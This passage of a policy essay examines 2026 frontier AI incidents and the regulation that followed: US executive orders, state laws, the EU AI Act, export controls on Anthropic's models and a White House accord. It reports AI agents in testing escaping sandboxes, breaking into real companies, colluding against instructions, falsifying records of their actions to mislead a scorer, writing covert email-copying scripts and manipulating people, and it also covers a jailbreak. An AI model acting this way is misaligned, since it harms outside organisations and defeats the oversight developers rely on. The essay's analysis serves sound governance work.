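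OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, the earliest in April. In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

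Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on another party's system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. In December 2025, researchers working on a model from the Chinese firm Alibaba described agents that had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission.

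The models are also getting better at this kind of attack. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that a coming model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber security in the company's own safety framework. OpenAI classified Astra at that level on 1 September, two days before it began releasing the model. Roughly, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The classification describes what Astra can do, so it does not show that Astra will attack anyone.

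Cyber intrusion by AI under development therefore meets most of the criteria for a specific threat. We know the cause, the route and the kind of victim, and it has already happened. The likelihood is harder to state. In Anthropic's review, about one run in 23,500 ended in a break-in. At OpenAI, some 700 of tens of thousands of agents, perhaps 1% to 3%, joined the attack. An insurer could not use either figure to set a premium, because the agents did not act independently. One of OpenAI's agents told the others once it had found a way in.

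Counts of incidents have a different weakness because people report more of what they have just read about. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the month to 7 August, compared with a peak of 10.5 in March. But the news about Hugging Face broke in the middle of the later period, so publicity may explain some of the increase.

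The harm so far has been small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), concedes that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This prediction is unusually specific about the cause, the route, the date and the amount of damage. But he gives no probability, and the step from dozens of servers to a large share of the internet is his own judgement.

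### Dangerous research or careless testing?

If these break-ins happened only because companies tested their models carelessly, governments could regulate the testing and leave the research alone. A good deal of evidence supports this explanation.

In late May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise what this meant, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened.

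OpenAI had also left some of its best protections off during these tests. It did not run its software that reads an agent's written reasoning and flags suspicious plans. OpenAI estimates that this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a later experiment, the instructions and controls used with ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold.

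Anthropic's case looks even more like carelessness. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside contractor, so they had some reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where alignment means getting a model to act as its developers intend. *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* (Molige, 2026), written by an employee of a security vendor, similarly treats such incidents as failures of infrastructure, not just of AI.

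Carelessness explains only part of what happened at OpenAI. The company had tested the isolated computers in which its agents ran, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. During one training run that fed into the main model, agents also tried more and more often to get around their limits, and the training process sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI's researchers did not want this trait, but their method of making the model more capable appears to have strengthened it.

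If a company had made the same lapses in 2023, leaving its monitors off and its test computers badly sealed, almost certainly nothing would have happened, because the models of that time could not carry out a long attack. Amodei makes a similar point about why he thought a slowdown made little sense then. The lapses and the model's capability were therefore both necessary for the attack. The company still needed better safeguards, but its lapses do not make the model less dangerous.

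Better safeguards alone may not be enough, either. If one agent in a hundred would attack an outside company, a developer running 20,000 agents would have 200 attackers. Making such agents a hundred times rarer would still leave two, and each can do more damage as models improve. Sealing off a test environment is also of limited use if the model can persuade someone to open it. According to the Hindustan Times, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 actions in August in which models tried to manipulate people to get results, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

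There is some evidence that more advanced models behave better. Of the three Anthropic models, only the newest stopped after identifying its target as real. Opus 4.7 also identified its target as real but continued, while Mythos 5 first noted that it might be on the real internet, then concluded through further reasoning that it was not. Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. But later, in November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that some unreleased models were more capable than anything on the market but harder to control in internal tests, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios.

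Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how developers build and test their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence" theory. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that they will do the same for much more capable ones. The July incident is consistent with both views. It supports strict rules on how laboratories contain and monitor their models. It would support stopping the research only if containment can't keep up with capability, and one badly monitored test isn't enough evidence of that.

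### Help with biological weapons

The fear is that a chatbot could teach someone who wants to make a dangerous pathogen but lacks the training. The sequence leading to harm is clear. The person gets the material, the chatbot explains each step and corrects mistakes, and the finished pathogen infects people. But nobody can say when this would happen, and the likelihood depends on how much the chatbot adds to what the person could find in a library or online.

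Developers have acted on this fear without proof. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice in this way. Two months later OpenAI classified its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability, also as a precaution. These precautions are weak evidence of danger, because a company might take them with a harmless model that it could not prove safe.

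The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. About half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, while the others could use only the internet. The participants then tried a series of laboratory tasks that resemble the work of making a virus. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it.

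This result was reassuring but fragile. Only four of the 77 people in the AI group finished, compared with five of the 76 in the other group, so two more finishers would have put the AI group ahead. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made the novices a little less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

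The trial also tested models that developers have since replaced several times, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models has appeared. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might benefit more from a model than novices do because they can tell when it is wrong. A government could reasonably conclude that mid-2025 chatbots had not made it easy for amateurs to make viruses, but it could conclude little about the models now in training.

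For a law about research, when the danger arises matters more than the exact size of the effect. A would-be attacker has no access to a model while it stays in the laboratory, so safeguards at release can deal with much of this danger. Rules on research would still have a purpose if thieves could steal the model's weights, if an employee could misuse the model, or if the developer planned to publish the weights, since the developer can't recall them once they are public.

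### Losing control

In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control as a practical condition in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition, OpenAI lost control in July. For about a week it did not know that its agents were carrying out an attack, so it could not stop them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the incident the same way in November and said the same could easily happen in financial markets, according to the Hindustan Times.

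But OpenAI regained control. Its monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company began stopping the tests. People who fear extinction worry about a system that nobody can ever shut down, because it has copied itself elsewhere, deceived its developers or taken over the means of stopping it. No published incident comes close to this. Anthropic found no case in which its models had tried to copy themselves elsewhere or pursued a goal of their own.

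The danger becomes unspecific at the step from a brief loss of control to a permanent one. People have told detailed stories about how this might happen, but each depends on abilities that current systems lack or have not shown. The July attack makes some early parts of these stories more believable. Agents cooperated against their instructions, and some gave up the chance of passing their own test to help the group. Others refused to join, and some agents wrote that the attack was clearly unethical and left.

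Expert estimates vary too widely to settle whether advanced AI research poses a specific threat. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. Between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance at 10% or more. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that he thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everybody within a decade. That is far above the 0.38% that experienced forecasters gave for extinction by 2100. These people have read much of the same evidence, so more reading is unlikely to bring their estimates closer.

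The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that a danger can justify stopping even if nobody can locate it. He imagines someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop precisely because she doesn't know where the edge is. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a date or a detailed account of how disaster would happen before acting. However, the driver knows that there is a canyon, while much of the disagreement among AI experts is about whether the danger exists.

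### AI that builds AI

The last danger is that AI could speed up AI research. AI already writes code and runs experiments for the companies that develop it. If it makes researchers faster, they build a better model sooner, and that model makes them faster still. People call this loop recursive self-improvement, and a very rapid version an intelligence explosion.

Speed alone could matter. Suppose a company takes twelve months to build each new model and six months to test it properly. If AI doubles the pace of building, the next model is ready just as the tests end. At four times the pace, it is ready after three months, when the tests are half finished. The company then has to wait, test less, or let AI do the testing, which is sensible only if it already trusts the AI.

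In September 2026, more than twenty researchers set out this concern in a joint paper. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Critics of the industry and senior people within it rarely sign the same warning. The paper's tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. But these extrapolations depend on the trend continuing, and research may include steps that don't speed up, such as waiting for chips or for a long experiment to finish.

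AI companies' own reports are mixed. Amodei writes that self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry, but Anthropic has found no sustained twofold speed-up in its own progress. By late November, Amodei's position was that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. These statements are compatible, since self-improvement can begin long before it doubles the pace of progress, but they mean that the danger is still a forecast.

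Automated research is dangerous only because of what it leads to. Governments have almost always welcomed faster research in itself. Exame reports that a mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved since 1859, and that specialists in checking proofs by computer said they had verified it. A rule against using AI to speed up research would also restrict work like this, unless it applied only to AI used for research on AI itself.

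However, a company can use one model to build the next without releasing either, so a law that covers only products might never apply. Controlling the least specific danger therefore depends most on rules that apply before release.

### The case that AI is normal

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who object to using extinction estimates in policy, compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they expect people to adopt it gradually, over decades, and to keep control of it by familiar means, not because they think it is unimportant.

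"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that a research breakthrough doesn't bring sudden danger, because systems take time to move from the laboratory into the world. Hospitals, banks and power stations adopt new software slowly because mistakes can do serious harm and regulators are watching, so society has time to respond. The paper also separates capability from power. It argues that a very capable system is harmless if nobody gives it the means to act, and that engineers already know many ways to limit what a program may do, such as narrow permissions and automatic cut-offs. On this account, the classic story of an AI disaster assumes that people would give enormous power to a system that had never proved itself in smaller jobs.

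Narayanan and Kapoor think misuse is best stopped by defenses outside the model. If a user requests a polite email asking for a payment, the model has no information about whether the recipient is a customer or a fraud victim. The email provider and the bank are more likely to detect fraud because they can see where the message goes and what happens next. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that governments should strengthen the defenses of likely targets. These defenses also work against attackers who don't use AI, and they don't depend on every AI developer being careful.

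The Hugging Face attack supports this account in one respect. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Both companies have since fixed the flaws involved or started to. A defender of the normal view can say that this was a security failure like many others, that it did limited damage, and that everyone's defences have improved as a result.

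In another respect, the attack is awkward for them. Their argument that adoption is slow doesn't apply to a model in testing, because nobody has to adopt it. OpenAI's agents also gained access to the internet that the company hadn't given them. And victims can defend themselves only if they notice an attack. When Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations that its models had broken into, neither had detected anything.

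Existing law covers some of this, but imperfectly. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement. But the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A negligence lawsuit looks more promising. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss. OpenAI has already admitted that it should have responded sooner to some early signs, but the damage was so small that there might not be much to claim. A lawsuit also depends on the affected organisation learning of the break-in.

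The normal view probably holds for most of what AI companies do, including most misuse of their products. It is less convincing when companies test models that can attack outside systems, because the danger comes before anyone adopts the models and the people at risk have no dealings with the company.

### Waiting for evidence

People who accept all these facts may still disagree about whether governments should act now. AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so a government may act too early, with rules that don't work, or too late to be prepared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than thirty countries supported, calls this an "evidence dilemma". It resembles the Collingridge dilemma.

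In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should rest on evidence. They recommend judging AI by the risk it adds to what people could already do with other tools, the comparison Hong's trial made for biology. They also argue that governments should help produce the evidence rather than wait for it. Governments would encourage testing before release, require developers to be more open about their safety work, and protect outside researchers who look for faults.

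Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry that people will use demands for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and oil companies did in the 1980s. A high standard of proof leads governments to address dangers that are easy to measure and neglect new or diffuse ones. AI companies also control much of the relevant information, so a government that waits for proof may depend on them to supply it.

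Requests for evidence can be legitimate, despite the history of tobacco. People also demanded restrictions on recombinant DNA, and the evidence showed that the danger was slight. The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since Casper and colleagues say that the first aim of regulation should be to find and study risks. They differ mainly over who should bear the burden of uncertainty. If a developer can't show what its model will do, Casper and colleagues see a reason for the government to demand more information, while under a strict reading of evidence-based policy this is a reason to leave the developer alone.

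The companies' warnings are also suspect because they may serve the companies' own interests. Calling a product dangerous can make it sound valuable. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November and announced a delay to its next model eleven days later, on a schedule that no outsider can check. But self-interest can't fully explain the accounts of the July incident, since OpenAI gained little from admitting that it had failed to notice its own agents breaking into another company, and Hugging Face had independently reported the attack.

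Waiting is safer if small accidents come before large ones. OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot", and one of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agrees but adds that it might be the last one we get. Wijk and colleagues give a reason to take this seriously in the investigators' report. They found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their actions because they expected the scorer to read them. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. If later models do this well, a company may be unable to tell whether its logs look clean because nothing went wrong or because the agents edited them.

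For now, companies decide what outsiders can learn. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied a single week of activity. They had to let the company remove non-public information, though they say it removed nothing important beyond what they note. METR has since urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. Another of the four, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo is allowed to publish unfavourable findings, but it can't repeat what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

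## What have governments required of AI developers, and on what grounds?

Apollo Research can examine OpenAI's models only because OpenAI agreed to it. A government can require a company to disclose information, and the United States first required this of AI developers in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI.

### Reports on training runs

A president needs a statute to give orders to private firms, and Biden used the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, mainly so that the government could get military goods first. It also lets officials demand information about industries that national defence depends on.

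Biden's order required companies to notify the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe the training, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and what happened when testers tried to make the model misbehave. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

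The order applied to research well before a model's release, but it didn't limit what anyone could train. It named three dangers: models might help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control by deceiving people. It explained how each danger could arise but not how likely it was. That omission is easier to defend in a reporting rule than in a ban.

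Critics objected that Congress had meant the Act to secure goods such as tanks and steel, not to supervise software. No court settled the point. The Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Probably no released model had crossed the threshold by then, so the government probably learned little from the order about the models that worried it most.

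### Three state laws

States can regulate under their police power without relying on a wartime statute. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The institute, a conservative think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

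California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is meant to prevent catastrophic harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

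This definition describes the risk specifically enough for a company to assess it. It specifies how large the harm must be and mostly how it must come about, though "evading control" could lead to harm in almost any way. Its only standard for likelihood is that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A developer who puts the chance at one in a million and another who puts it at one in ten could reasonably disagree about whether the risk meets that standard.

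New York's legislature passed a stricter law than California's, the RAISE Act, in 2025. It set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries and prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition, lowered the threshold to California's 50, and otherwise brought the Act close to California's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either law by also requiring outside audits.

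These requirements apply before release as well as after, since California's developers must assess the risks of using their models internally. But none of the three states forbids any research. A California developer whose assessment found serious risks would have to report them, and could then continue training unless its published safety plan required it to stop. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its plan. But the developer writes the plan, and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

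California's list of reportable incidents also leaves out some near misses. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is physically injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face in July injured nobody, but some of the agents had falsified records of what they did, so OpenAI's lawyers could probably have argued either way about whether the law required a report. A law meant to collect evidence of danger would do better to cover near misses, as aviation reporting systems do.

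### Europe regulates the market

The European Union passed the AI Act mainly under its authority over the single market, which helps explain why most duties under the Act begin when a company offers something for sale or use. The Act exempts work before release. It also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a laboratory could use such a model for years without being subject to the Act.

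Under these exemptions, OpenAI could argue that the Act never applied to the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The Act does cover tests in real-world conditions, but this refers to planned trials, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents sealed off. A regulator might answer that the model was helping to build products that OpenAI sells in Europe, but it is unclear whether the European Commission's guidelines on internal use would cover this.

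A company that puts a model on the European market has extra duties if it trained the model using more than 10^25 operations. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any "systemic risks", report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. Systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", a far looser definition than California's. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, narrows it to four main dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

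A training run can reach the European threshold months before it reaches the American one. Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second, so they pass the European threshold of 10^25 after about two weeks and the American threshold of 10^26 after nearly five months. A European regulator could therefore learn of a model while most of its training was still to come.

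The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. So the EU can keep a dangerous model off its market, which no American state law allows, but its power over what happens in the laboratory is much less certain.

### Eighteen days in June

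The US government returned to the subject later, on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary review of frontier models. According to S&P Global (2026), developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release and help officials choose "trusted partners" to use the model early. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The order dealt with models nearly ready for release, and OpenAI called it the "cyber" order.

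A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards for public use. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. He required it to get a licence before exporting or transferring Mythos or Fable to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to the text of the letter in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

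Officials gave more than one reason. In the letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic understood from its conversations with the government that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. An official also told reporters that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

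These reasons are compatible. A foreign service might use the jailbreak to find flaws in American computers, and a few weeks' delay would give the government time to fix some of them. But Lutnick did not explain in his letter which military uses the models made possible, and the two sides described the jailbreak very differently.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the jailbreak could turn Fable into a cyber weapon. News reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when it refused. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, compares this account with Anthropic's and finds the facts unclear.

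In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic answered that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic added that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, hardly anyone could release a new model.

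That last argument is good even if Anthropic understated this jailbreak. A rule that requires perfect safeguards has the same defect as the strong precautionary principle, because no developer can satisfy it. The government would need to say how much a jailbreak must add to what an attacker can already do to justify restrictions. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. The restrictions also took the models away from people who use them to find and repair flaws.

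Lutnick lifted the control in two steps. On 26 June, he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. He wrote that he had evaluated the "diversion risks" and found suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

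The government had stopped a model that the public was using, and it lifted the controls in return for several commitments. Anthropic promised to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter as quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. It had also added a safeguard against the jailbreak, and the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

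The order affected research, though it did not forbid training. Foreign employees, some of whom may have been best placed to fix the jailbreak, could not use the models until the first step on 26 June.

### Was access an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation under the same Act lets officials tell a particular company that it needs a licence if its goods might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries.

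The Commerce Department has often used such "is-informed" letters to stop sales of advanced chips to particular buyers in China. The letters take effect immediately and stay private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented. The order used a regulation about a few hostile governments to cut off people such as a Canadian accountant.

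The larger legal problem is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. The user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

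The government's best reply, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, is that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it millions of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the export rules don't treat ordinary software that way. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as exporting it.

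Rozenshtein found the government's legal theory more plausible, though he wrote before the letter became public. He suggested that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contained the information needed to build a cyber weapon. That theory would support controlling dangerous answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which was the fact in dispute.

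Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. Because the control ended through negotiation, without a court judgment, the next company to receive such a letter will know little more about its rights than Anthropic did.

### A danger that only officials could assess

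The danger in this case was fairly specific, since Lutnick could name the model, the likely attackers and the kind of attack. But outsiders lacked the evidence to judge whether the jailbreak made that attack more likely. The NSA had the same difficulty with cryptography in the 1970s.

Secrecy of this kind can hide a weak case or a bad motive. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. These events don't prove that Lutnick acted in retaliation, but published evidence would have made the order much easier to defend against that suspicion.

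Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for that evidence in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what tests the decision was based on, whether other public models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether the department had held the consultation and given the public notice that the 2018 Act requires before it controls an emerging technology. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting, so keeping a jailbreak from attackers was no reason to refuse to answer.

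Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, gave the government's fullest defence in July. When a House committee asked about Amazon's role, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, citing the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Other departments had not reviewed the letter, but Kessler said the law doesn't require them to review is-informed letters. When Representative Keith Self asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement, Kessler said he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

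Part of this defence is sound. A new regulation can take a year, and officials could not have waited for public comments if a foreign service really could have used Fable to attack American networks. But the need for speed justifies an order on the first day better than on the eighteenth, because by then officials had had time to publish a standard, even if they kept the technical details secret.

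The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the episode revealed an almost unlimited power. It complains that the president's officials can withdraw a model without publishing reasons or meeting a set threshold, so companies can't challenge the decision in court. A future administration could use the same power against a company whose model it considered "too woke". Cato also doubts that agreements are voluntary if the government can punish a company that declines.

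Cato overstates the legal point, since Legion LegalTech did go to court. But the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual rules for reviewing agency decisions. A challenger generally has to show that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, not just that the officials' evidence was poor.

The concern it raises about voluntary agreements is better supported. During the same weeks, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said this should not become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Kessler told Congress that companies now know his office has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the June order. In the autumn, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls and other powers against AI companies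 that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and it wants Congress to establish a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress must act if the federal government intends to control when models are available. So the disagreement is mainly about what the government must show before using this power, rather than whether it should have it.

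### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, after the summer's break-ins, President Trump signed a one-page accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The White House did not repeat the June order. The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

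No statute backs the accord, so nobody can enforce it directly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive consumers and might treat a broken public promise as deception, but the text is only one page long, so a company would have many ways to argue that it kept its promise.

On 4 October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew what authority he would have. The force began work with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Scott Kupor, one of its leaders, said the government would not simply wait for companies to say they had done their work. He suggested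 that outside auditors report to company boards while officials keep the ability to check (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). He opposed a general slowdown in development because rival countries would continue.

The promises became more precise when officials met the companies again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the White House said the companies had agreed to. By 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and is to announce controls that keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it will aim to have an independent board committee finish reviewing its compliance.

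The promise about computer systems addresses what went wrong in July and would apply while a model is still in testing. In this respect, the voluntary promise covers laboratory work better than the EU's binding law does. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

### Asking for information first

| Measure | Legal power | Danger named | Does it reach training or internal testing? | What could officials stop? |
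|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023–25 | Defense Production Act | Weapons, cyberattacks, evading control | Yes, through reports | Nothing |
| State laws, from 2026 | Police power | Mass casualties or vast damage | Yes, through plans and reports | Nothing directly |
| EU AI Act, enforced since August 2026 | Authority over the single market | Systemic risk | Partly | Sale or use in the EU |
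| US executive order, June 2026 | None needed | Mainly cyberattacks | Only just before release | Nothing |
| Export-control order, 12–30 June 2026 | Export Control Reform Act | Use by foreign military intelligence | Through foreign staff | Foreign access; in practice, all access |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None | Models acting in unintended ways | Yes, by promise | Nothing |

Governments have mostly asked AI developers for information, and none of these measures clearly lets an official stop a training run. The only halt applied to a model that was already on sale, and the reason was an attack that nobody had shown to have happened. A few weeks later, AI agents in testing broke into another company, and the federal government responded mainly with a voluntary accord. The available legal powers partly explain the difference between these responses. Lutnick could use export law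 against a product with foreign customers, but that law is poorly suited to an American laboratory that tests a model on its own computers.

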